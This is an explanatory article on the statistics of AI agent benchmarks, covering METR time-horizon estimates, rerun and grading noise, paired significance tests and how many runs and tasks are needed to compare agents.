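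A range from 50% to 100% is too wide to plan a budget around, which is the main argument for forecasts that assume a formula. Singh and Singh accept that such forecasts can be scientifically useful, and that the evidence for them is how well they predict results not used in the fit. An evaluator with 64 attempts per task can fit the curve to 16 of them and compare its prediction with the measured pass@64. If a formula passes this test on many models and benchmarks, it is reasonable to trust it somewhat beyond the measured number of attempts on a similar model or benchmark. The beta-binomial results suggest also testing it on benchmarks with isolated hard tasks. Singh and Singh recommend reporting the measured values, the range that the data allow and the forecast separately.

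### METR's time horizon

The best-known fitted curve in agent evaluation comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper by the research non-profit METR. It defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task the agent has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

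The suite that METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They belong to 79 families of related tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six attempts per task for each agent. Task lengths are usually the geometric mean of successful human attempts, but 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate instead. METR then fits a logistic curve for each agent, in which p is the probability of success on a task of length t:

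log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The time horizon is the value of t at which the curve crosses 50%, which is 2^(α/β). If an agent has a horizon of one hour and β is 0.7, the curve gives a success rate of 67% at 30 minutes, 33% at two hours and 20% at four hours. It reaches 80% at about 15 minutes, which is the agent's 80% horizon.

METR calculates the confidence interval with a hierarchical bootstrap over task families, tasks and attempts, as the course page *AI Doubling Rate* describes. Each repetition resamples at all three levels, refits the curve and records where it crosses 50%. The interval accounts for related tasks and repeated attempts, but not for errors in the human times or uncertainty about whether a logistic curve is the right shape.

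### Why the intervals are so wide and lopsided

In March 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, attributes the wide interval to a nearly saturated benchmark. She adds that long tasks are scarce and that the time humans need for them is more often a guess. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

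Tasks that an agent passes about half the time are the most informative about its 50% horizon. According to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critical post from April 2026, Opus 4.6 passed 94% of attempts at tasks lasting between 16 minutes and about an hour. Its 98% success rate on the 82 tasks under four minutes therefore adds almost no information about its 50% horizon.

The same shortage makes the interval lopsided. Many successes on shorter tasks keep the lower limit from falling far. The upper limit depends on failures at long tasks, and some bootstrap samples contain few of them. In those samples, the fitted curve declines slowly and crosses 50% at a very long task length. For Opus 4.6, the lower limit is less than half the estimate, and the upper limit is more than five times the estimate. The upper limit is also beyond the longest tasks in the suite, which take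 about 30 hours, so it is an extrapolation.

The post complained that METR's graph cut off the top of this interval, and that the intervals of models with obviously different abilities overlap. A METR researcher agreed that the intervals are large but replied that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which all the models share. If the tasks happen to favor AI agents, every model's horizon rises together, so two models can differ significantly even if their intervals overlap. The researcher thought the solution was to present this uncertainty better, and accepted that the task suite could not measure Opus 4.6 accurately. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

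The obvious solution is to add long tasks, but the researcher said money is not the only obstacle. One new set, MirrorCode, became partly saturated while METR and Epoch AI were still developing it. METR released a larger update in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should help with the upper limits, but estimated human times add uncertainty that resampling tasks and attempts does not capture.

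### Is the logistic curve right?

The curve can miss the data even in the middle of its range. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, although the leading models' horizons were in that range that year. One or two extra successes could noticeably raise a horizon. The post's main example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed about 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours but had an estimated horizon of only 59 minutes. It had failed every attempt at the six tasks of two to four hours, most of them cybersecurity contests, and those failures pulled the whole curve down.

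The post also suggested that the logistic formula produces the exponential trend almost automatically. A METR researcher replied that other curves give the same trend. He thinks it arises because the tasks' lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and the models' raw scores improve at a roughly constant rate. Another reader dropped the logistic curve and tested, at each task length, whether the success rate on tasks of about that length could be 50%. The trend was similar, but the intervals were somewhat wider. The logistic formula narrows the intervals by letting results on much shorter and longer tasks influence the estimate, which is legitimate only if the formula is right.

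Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested the formula more thoroughly in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced the straight line in log₂(t) with a spline, a flexible curve, which has the same shape for all 26 models. The fitted curve is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI models. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

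Nguyen and Fithian fitted their two versions to some task families and predicted the results on others. Both versions did better than a logistic baseline on all 12 measures. For models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the estimates changed substantially, and some fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. This is direct evidence that the choice of formula can shift estimates by more than all the uncertainty those intervals cover. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in horizons, but they see no reason for the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay roughly linear for tasks longer than those tested so far.

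METR's own analyses support much of this. In a January note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) said that some kind of spline would be better than the logistic curve, which has only two parameters and so ties the 20%, 50% and 80% horizons together. An agent that gets better at long tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon because the curve becomes flatter. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in the fitting method had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with smaller effects on earlier models. It warned that as the task suite saturated, the results were becoming more sensitive to such modeling choices.

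Human completion times add further uncertainty. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including this uncertainty made the intervals 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor does not change the slope of the trend. The trend is therefore much better established than any single model's horizon. However, METR may have recruited stronger people for harder tasks, an untested possibility that could change the slope as well as the horizons.

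### Token budgets and runs cut off early

A time horizon also depends on how many tokens the agent may use. AISI estimated 80% horizons on its cybersecurity tasks at several token budgets. At the current frontier, the horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. The fitted trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of five months to about three.

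A fixed token limit plausibly explains both effects. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a task takes a human, so the limit cuts off the longest tasks first. Newer models would then lose more from the limit, because they can solve more of those tasks. Resampling results from a single budget can't reveal this, because every bootstrap sample has the same limit.

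METR sets the token limit high enough for success rates to level off, then checks afterwards whether the agent had enough tokens. In a review of capability metrics, METR notes that this doesn't work if success rates never level off. A high limit can also make a benchmark too easy. AISI, quoted in the review, explained that without the limit of 2.5 million tokens, success rates were so high that "time horizons become impossible to calculate". Evaluators who raise the limit therefore also need harder tasks.

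Since runs with large token budgets are expensive, evaluators would like to predict their results from shorter runs. The Kaplan-Meier method can use runs that were cut off early, but it gives no estimate beyond the longest run. To extrapolate further, evaluators need a formula for how the chance of success on a task grows with tokens.

*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reason why a benchmark's average success rate often rises steadily with the logarithm of the token budget. The study found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a given task varies little on a logarithmic scale, so the chance of success rises in a fairly steep S-shape around the number typically needed. These curves rise at different budgets for different tasks, so their average is smooth.

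Bayesian fits of this kind could distinguish successive generations of models using 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens, or at most 20 million tokens in total. The full evaluation, with five runs of up to 50 million tokens on each of 107 tasks, can use almost 27 billion. It is harder to predict what the newer generation will achieve at 50 million tokens. New models solve tasks that earlier ones could not, and Jorgensen and colleagues found it hard to predict which tasks those would be. They conclude that evaluators will have to keep doing longer runs.

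## Experiments that run the same agent many times

Repeated runs show directly how much an agent's score varies. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on SWE-bench Verified: Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model; DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained further for coding; and Devstral-2, a larger coding model. They ran each model with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, and at two temperatures, zero and the one its developer recommends. They ran each of the twelve configurations ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

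The table gives the average pass rate of each configuration and the standard deviation of its ten scores.

| Model | Scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | nano-agent | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 16.4% ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 23.9% ± 1.4 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.4% ± 1.5 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
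| Devstral-2 | nano-agent | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 63.8% ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2 | R2E-Gym | 34.9% ± 1.5 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of the ten runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, depending on the configuration. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average, while three draws span only 1.7. The standard deviation is therefore better for comparing studies with different numbers of runs.

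Results on individual tasks vary much more between runs than the totals do. With R2E-Gym, DeepSWE-preview has a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so a typical set of five attempts includes both a pass and a failure on 37% of the tasks. For Devstral-2 with nano-agent, the figure is 27%. The total stays fairly steady because lucky passes on some tasks offset unlucky failures on others.

### Rerun noise and the binomial standard error

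At a pass rate of 31.4%, the binomial formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for one run of 500 tasks. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.0 points across ten runs of DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent. The binomial figure is larger because it also includes uncertainty from sampling the tasks, whereas all ten runs used the same tasks. Rerun noise makes up roughly a quarter of the binomial variance here, and differences between tasks make up the rest.

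The standard error of 1.0 points applies when a developer reruns the benchmark after changing a scaffold, and the 2.1 applies to claims about other bugs. Averaging ten runs reduces the first to 0.3 points but the second only to about 1.8. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a study of small coding agents, reports that one unchanged agent scored between 8 and 11 out of 58 in ten public runs. That range suggests a standard deviation of about one task, while the binomial formula gives nearly three, so rerun noise appears to be the smaller of the two there as well.

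The standard deviation of 1.0 is itself uncertain because it comes from only ten runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, its 95% confidence interval is 0.7 to 1.8. The formula based on each task's own pass rate is more precise because it uses all 5,000 attempts, but it assumes that results on different tasks vary independently. An overloaded server, for example, could make many tasks fail in the same run, and total scores would then vary more than the formula predicts.

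The published figures allow a rough check for anything that disturbed whole runs. If pass rates follow a beta distribution that matches either pass@5 or pass^5, the standard deviation across reruns should be 1.3 to 1.4 points for DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym and 1.1 to 1.2 points for Devstral-2 with nano-agent. The measured values were 1.5 and 1.1, so there is little sign of such a disturbance.

### Why temperature 0 does not make agents repeatable

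At temperature 0, a model always picks the most probable next token, so identical runs should in theory give identical results. But in the experiment, the standard deviation stayed the same or rose in all six comparisons. With only ten runs each, chance could explain the increases, but temperature 0 clearly did not remove the noise. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's score by 11 points with one scaffold and 15 with the other.

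Runs of the same agent can differ even at temperature 0, mainly because computers round the results of arithmetic. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on the hardware and on which other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can change which one is more probable, and the model then continues from a different text. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, two runs typically diverged at the 5th token at the usual temperature and at the 56th at temperature 0.

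Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such split between two runs of Qwen3-32B on a bug from Django, a Python web framework. At temperature 0, both runs produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and inserted its code in the wrong place. The second searched a whole directory, found the right place and passed.

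One pair of runs can't show how often an early split decides the outcome. Runs can also take different routes to the same result. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a desktop computer, GPT-6 Astra successfully cleaned up a column of film titles in a spreadsheet in all five runs, but needed from two to seven batches of actions.

### Newer models

That spreadsheet task is one of 50 that *cua-speedrun* selected from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. In five runs of GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort, 42 tasks passed every time, two passed four times and six never passed. Pass@1 was 87.2% and pass@5 was 88.0%, so retries added almost nothing. The two tasks that failed once did so in the same run, so four runs scored 88% and the other scored 84%, a standard deviation of 1.8 points. The binomial standard error for 50 tasks at this pass rate is 4.7 points.

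The same model's scores varied more between runs on harder tasks. *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific programs and scored them by the share of running time they saved. Over three runs, the standard deviation was 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview, a model from Tencent. Three runs are too few to tell which agent is steadier, because a measured standard deviation of 2.5 is then compatible with a true value from 1.3 to 16. On an earlier version of the benchmark, eight agents with three runs each had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points.

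These results suggest that rerun noise depends at least as much on the tasks as on the model. An agent's score varies little between runs on a benchmark where it passes nearly everything, and varies more where many tasks are at the edge of its ability. Benchmark maintenance can increase this noise by removing tasks that agents always pass. For example, Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from its version 4.0 because all the latest models passed them five times out of five.

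### Has consistency improved along with capability?

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers set the temperature to zero for models that allow users to change it.

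Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the observed pass rate on a task. A task scores 1 if all five attempts have the same result, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Consistency was low for all the models, and the newest ones were not reliably better on both benchmarks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more between runs.

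Another possible explanation is that the formula treats five failures as just as consistent as five passes, so a model that fails every run gets a perfect score. A model that improves from never passing a task to passing it half the time becomes less consistent by this measure, although its users are better off. Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but that is hard to accept for this one. A trend in pass^5 would show more directly whether users can rely on newer agents.

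By the same measure, GPT-6 Astra would score a near-perfect 0.97 on the 50 OSWorld tasks. But these tasks are too different from GAIA's for us to conclude that consistency has improved since mid-2026.

### Machines, time limits and simulated users

In Anthropic's *Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals* (2026), the same Claude model and scaffold attempted Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, under six settings that differed only in computing resources. The agent scored 6 percentage points higher under the most generous setting than under the strictest (p < 0.01), and the share of attempts that ended in infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%. Tripling the specified resources did not clearly change the score (p = 0.40), so the improvement in score became clear only above that level.

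Time limits can matter even more. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of the failed attempts on a repaired version of the same benchmark had run out of time, with the share ranging from 18% to 68% depending on the scaffold. At the standard limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's Codex scaffold than with Terminus-2, a simpler one. Limits up to 32 times as long closed most of that gap and reduced the gap for GPT-5.4 mini from 30 points to 5. Much of the apparent difference in ability was therefore due to speed. A slow connection to the model would probably also lower scores on such a benchmark.

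Terminal-Bench 4.0 now allows eight hours for every task. Following Anthropic's method, its developers gave agents far more resources than they needed and then chose settings that did not affect the final score. They report fewer timeouts and errors than with version 3.0.

Some infrastructure failures remove tasks from the score. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini. The missing 23 tasks leave the full score uncertain by up to 4.6 points, which is more than the noise across reruns in most of the configurations Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

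The effects of hosting providers and simulated users are harder to isolate. Bjarnason and colleagues ran two models on their own machines and the third through Mistral's online service, so any effect of the host is mixed up with differences between the models. On τ-bench, a language model plays the customer, so variation between runs combines the agent's randomness with the customer's, and five ordinary runs can't separate them.

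### Variation in grading

Grading the same work twice isolates the noise in the grader. Liu and colleagues regraded 173 finished programs from Accelerate Bench, 96 by GPT-6 Astra and 77 by Hy4-Preview, without running either agent again. Grading noise alone gave each agent's score a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Most running times were stable, but ten programs were graded correct one time and incorrect the other. Seven of these had numerical errors close to the permitted limit, and many tasks use new test inputs each time, which can push such errors across it. The other three failed to run in one of the two gradings.

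Grading explains an estimated one-third or so of the variance between GPT-6 Astra's runs. The 95% interval for that share is 7% to 330%, so three runs are too few to estimate with any precision how much of the noise comes from the agent and how much from the grader.

Model graders also add randomness. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used a panel of language models to find benchmark tests that require more than the instructions specify. Repeating the same prompt changed the panel's verdict on 6 of 138 tasks. The changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled out in the overall error rates. However, the panel was judging tests, and an agent's work may be easier or harder to judge.

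*AgentLens* (2026) comes closer to ordinary agent evaluation. It combines pass/fail checks of the final result with scores from model judges on a 100-point index. Five runs of an agent based on the model GLM-5.1 had a mean of 67.3 and a standard deviation of 0.94. The pass/fail checks accounted for 60.5% of the variance, and 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. The judges scored new work in every run, so the remaining variance includes differences in the agent's work as well as any inconsistency in the judges' scoring.

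### Errors that every run shares

Repeated runs can't reveal faulty tasks, because the faults affect every run equally. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. In one task, the tests required a database file to stay byte-for-byte identical, a requirement missing from the instructions. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents changed by up to 12 points, and the pass rates on five tasks rose from at most 15% to more than 50%.

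Repeated runs also share the agent's configuration. Devstral-2 scored 63.5% with nano-agent and 34.9% with R2E-Gym, and neither score varied much between runs. An evaluator who had tried only R2E-Gym could have reported 34.9% with a standard error of 0.5 points, which would have been accurate for that combination but misleading about the model.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 attempts from 22 benchmarks to estimate how reliably each benchmark ranks agents, on a scale where 1 means the ranking reflects only lasting differences. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored 0.94 to 0.99, while rankings of the underlying models, meant to hold for other scaffolds too, scored 0.15 to 0.84. The data contained few repeated attempts with the same task, model and scaffold, so the researchers could not separate rerun noise from effects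 specific to a particular combination of the three.

Most repeated-run experiments keep even the wording of each task fixed. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, and many models did worse on the new versions, a weakness that ten runs with the original wording would not have shown.

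## Re-analyses of comparisons between agents

Two agents' scores can differ significantly even when their error bars overlap, so the many readers of scaling plots who treat overlap as a tie miss real differences. Suppose each agent's score has a standard error of 3 percentage points. The two 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between the scores exceeds 11.8 points. But if the estimates are independent, the standard error of their difference is 4.2 points, so the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap exceeds 8.3 points, which makes the gap significant at the 5% level. Waiting for the intervals to separate lowers the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.6%, but also misses many real gaps.

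### An interval for the difference

The independent calculation is itself too cautious when both agents attempt the same tasks. Agents tend to find the same tasks hard, so, as with METR's time horizons, part of the luck in the choice of tasks cancels out of the difference. The paired formula that Miller recommends takes this into account. If dᵢ is the difference between the agents' pass rates on task i, and d̄ is the average difference over M tasks, then

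standard error of d̄ = √(Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (M − 1)) / √M

When only the two scores and their standard errors are available, the same quantity is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the agents' pass rates across tasks. With standard errors of 3 points and r = 0.5, the standard error of the difference is 3 points instead of 4.2, and a gap of 5.9 points is significant. Miller asks evaluators to publish r for this reason. For tasks that share a source, the clustered version of the formula applies to the differences.

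Gaffke's interval also works for differences on small benchmarks. Each difference dᵢ lies between −1 and 1, so the evaluator rescales it to (dᵢ + 1)/2, which lies between 0 and 1, computes the interval, and converts the limits back.

### Exact tests for the same tasks

With one attempt per task, McNemar's test needs no bell-curve approximation. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks:

| | B passes | B fails |
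|---|---|---|
| A passes | 57 | 3 |
| A fails | 13 | 27 |

B leads 70% to 60%. The agents had the same result on 84 tasks, which therefore don't show which is better. B did better on 13 of the other 16. If the agents were equally good, each of those 16 tasks would be as likely to favor A as B, and the probability of a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would be 0.021, which is the p-value. Treating the two scores as independent gives a p-value of 0.14.

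The same 10-point lead would be much weaker evidence if the agents' results differed on more tasks. With 25 tasks that only B passed and 15 that only A passed, the p-value would be 0.15. The results must differ on at least six tasks for any lead to be significant at the 5% level, because five fair coin tosses all land the same way 6.25% of the time.

For repeated attempts, a permutation test can also check whether the agents differ. The evaluator computes dᵢ for every task, randomly keeps or flips the sign of each, and averages the results. The evaluator repeats the random flips and averaging perhaps 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these averages that are at least as far from zero as the observed average. With single attempts, this is McNemar's test. The permutation test assumes that if the agents are equally good, a difference of a given size on a task is equally likely to favor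 either one. A bootstrap that resamples tasks, keeping both agents' attempts at each task together, avoids that assumption and also gives an interval.

A similar procedure shuffles individual attempts between the agents within each task, but it tests only whether the agents differ on these particular tasks. With enough attempts, it will detect a difference even if that difference depends entirely on which tasks the benchmark contains.

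### One gap, two standard errors

Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with a version trained further by reinforcement learning, which gives the model a reward for each task it completes. Both ran in Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows, with 20 attempts per task. On the benchmark's 104 booking tasks, the base model scored 53.4% with a standard error of 3.3 points, and the trained model scored 62.7% with a standard error of 3.5 points.

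| Calculation for booking tasks | Gap | Standard error | Gap ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores treated as independent | 9.3 points | 4.8 points | 1.9 |
| Gap as published | 9.3 points | 1.1 points | 8.5 |

The first calculation falls just short of the ratio of 1.96 required for significance, while the second is well above it. The published error of 1.1 points covers only rerun noise on the same 104 tasks. It is not Miller's paired standard error, so the higher ratio can't be credited to pairing. The paper describes the 1.1 points only as a propagated error, but its other figures imply an average within-task variance of about 0.14 for the base model and 0.11 for the trained one. Dividing each variance by the 2,080 attempts, adding the results and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.1 points. The same calculation reproduces the published errors for the other four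 business areas.

For new booking tasks, the standard error depends on the correlation r, which the paper doesn't give. Any r above about 0.05 would make the gap significant, and r is almost certainly higher than that for a model and its own fine-tuned version. The published counts also support the improvement. The trained model did better on 62 tasks, worse on 24 and the same on 18. If both models were equally likely to do better on each of the 86 untied tasks, a split this uneven would occur less than once in a thousand times. So the gain very probably extends to new booking tasks, but its size is less certain than 9.3 ± 1.1 suggests.

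### The answer depends on k

Training raised pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8% across all 507 tasks, but the 95% intervals for the difference in pass@k included zero at k = 5 and k = 20. Milletarì and Kundu conclude that training mostly made the model more reliable on tasks it could already solve, without enabling it to solve many new ones.

The task counts fit this explanation. The base model failed all 20 attempts on 54 tasks, and the trained model passed 19 of those at least once. Since the two pass@20 scores were almost identical, the trained model must have failed all 20 attempts on a similar number of tasks that the base model had sometimes passed. Some of these changes are due to chance, because a task with a 5% pass rate has a 36% chance of failing all 20 attempts. The interval is also consistent with a modest gain. Even without pairing, it would extend only about 4 points on each side at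 k = 20, which rules out a 9-point gain but not one of 2 or 3 points.

Other models change places completely along the curve. *One Success Isn't Reliability* reports these results for four of its 18 models:

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed at least once in 20 attempts | Tasks passed in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 (79.1%) | 241 (47.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 (91.1%) | 128 (25.2%) |
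| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 (71.0%) | 231 (45.6%) |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 (93.9%) | 68 (13.4%) |

Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, by 9 points at pass@1 and trails it by 15 at pass@20. Both gaps are far larger than chance would explain. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are indistinguishable at pass@1, yet Astra passed more than three times as many tasks on every attempt. Anyone who reports a winner should therefore say at which k, and should choose it before seeing the curves. (The paper itself gives Kimi-K3 a pass^20 of 17.6%, because it uses the biased plug-in estimate.)

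### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard

A leaderboard makes the problem worse because readers compare every agent with every other. In August 2026, an analyst re-examined the public results of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covered 26 agents, 89 tasks and 52,104 attempts. The analyst fixed the methods before looking at the results, weighted all tasks equally, and compared each pair of agents with a bootstrap over tasks.

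The re-analysis could not separate 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbors in the ranking. The agents ranked 5th to 13th all scored between 62% and 67%. Among all 325 possible pairs, 23% could not be separated. The number of tasks limited the precision of the comparisons. The analyst had first suspected that the agents were inconsistent between attempts, but attempts at the same task agreed fairly well, with correlations of 0.5 to 0.8. Treating all 52,104 attempts as independent would have made the intervals about half as wide and produced many false distinctions between agents.

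With 325 comparisons at the 5% level, about 16 would be significant by chance even if all the agents were equally good. To deal with this, the analysis used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 5% × (its position ÷ m). That comparison and all those before it count as significant. On average, at most 5% of the differences found this way are false. About 250 differences were significant here, so perhaps a dozen could be wrong. The cutoff for the 250th p-value is 0.038. The Bonferroni correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, would require every p-value to be below 0.00015. The proof of the 5% limit covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Comparisons that share agents don't clearly satisfy either condition, so the limit is approximate.

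Milletarì and Kundu found significant differences between the two versions of Qwen on 164 of the 507 Thinkingbox tasks, without correcting for multiple comparisons. About 25 such differences would be expected if training had changed nothing, so most of the 164 are probably real, but the count doesn't show which ones.

The analyst called the 23% of pairs "statistically equivalent", which goes too far. A test may fail to detect a real difference because there is too little data. To show that two agents are practically equal, an evaluator has to choose a margin in advance, say 3 points, and show that a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely within it. The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests at 5%. Also, two agents that each tie with a third don't necessarily tie with each other. Almost every agent on the leaderboard ties with its neighbor, but the top and bottom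 agents are clearly different.

The re-analysis also compared scores for the same model with different scaffolds:

| Model | Scaffolds | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 points |

The analyst concluded that users should focus on choosing a scaffold rather than choosing between the top models. The ranges show that a score belongs to a combination of model and scaffold. But the comparison is uneven, because models next to each other in a ranking have close scores by construction, while each range runs from the worst scaffold to the best. A fair test would run several models in each of several scaffolds, but the analyst couldn't compare models within one scaffold using the public data. Time limits may also explain part of the ranges,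 as Buchanan and colleagues found for two scaffolds on a repaired version of the benchmark.

### How many runs and how many tasks

An evaluator can calculate in advance whether a comparison has a reasonable chance of success. The power of a test is the probability that it finds a difference of a given size if that difference exists. For two agents on the same fixed tasks, Bjarnason and colleagues give the number of complete benchmark runs per agent as

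n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/Δ)²

where s is the standard deviation between runs, Δ is the gap to detect, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power. The values of s below are the smallest, median and largest from their experiments on SWE-bench Verified.

| Gap to detect | s = 0.7 points | s = 1.5 points | s = 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
| 2 points | 2 runs | 9 runs | 13 runs |
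| 5 points | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs |

For the median case, detecting a 2-point gap takes 9,000 attempts across both agents, and detecting a 1-point gap takes 36,000. The formula treats s as known. If the evaluator has to estimate s from the same runs, the larger designs need about one more run per agent, and s can't be estimated from a single run.

Many papers report one run per agent. If the standard deviation between runs is s = 1.5 points, an agent that is truly 2 points better than another would score lower 17% of the time. The true gap would have to be about 6 points for a comparison of single runs to have 80% power.

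These figures apply only to the fixed benchmark. For a claim about new tasks, Miller's formula gives the required number of tasks:

M = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/N + σ_B²/N) / Δ²

Here N is the number of attempts per task, σ_A² and σ_B² are the agents' average within-task variances, and ω² is the variance across tasks of the difference between their true pass rates. More attempts shrink only the two within-task terms, as with a single agent's score.

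Miller's worked example assumes pass rates spread evenly from 0 to 100% and a correlation of 0.5 between the models. Because of a small arithmetic slip, it gives the variance ω² as 1/9 instead of 1/12, so detecting a 3-point gap without rerun noise takes about 730 questions, not 969. With nine attempts per task, detecting a 2-point gap would take about 2,400 tasks. Nine runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are therefore enough to show that one agent is 2 points better on those tasks, but not that it is better at fixing similar bugs in general.

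Under the same assumptions, the smallest gap that Terminal-Bench 2.0 can detect with its 89 tasks and five attempts per task is 11.5 points, and unlimited attempts would lower this only to 8.6. As expected with these limits, neighboring agents on the leaderboard could not be distinguished. The benchmark also could not show that two agents are equal, because even if their scores were identical, the 90% interval for the difference would extend almost 7 points in each direction.

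### Two training claims re-tested

Bjarnason and colleagues' data allow a comparison of DeepSWE-preview with Qwen3-32B, the model its developers trained further to produce a better coding agent. The table shows DeepSWE-preview's lead, with a standard error from ten runs of each model.

| Scaffold | Recommended temperatures | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| nano-agent | 15.0 ± 0.4 points | 4.0 ± 0.5 points |
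| R2E-Gym | 10.5 ± 0.6 points | −3.1 ± 0.7 points |

The results support the claim that training helped when the models run at the temperatures the developers recommend. The trained model beats its starting point in R2E-Gym, the scaffold used in training, and by even more in nano-agent, which was not used in training. Both leads are too large to be explained by the choice of 500 tasks, even without pairing. At temperature 0, however, the trained model does worse than its starting point in R2E-Gym. The recommended settings are the fairer test because people would normally use the model that way, but someone who had run only R2E-Gym at temperature 0 would have concluded, with a small p-value, that the training did harm.

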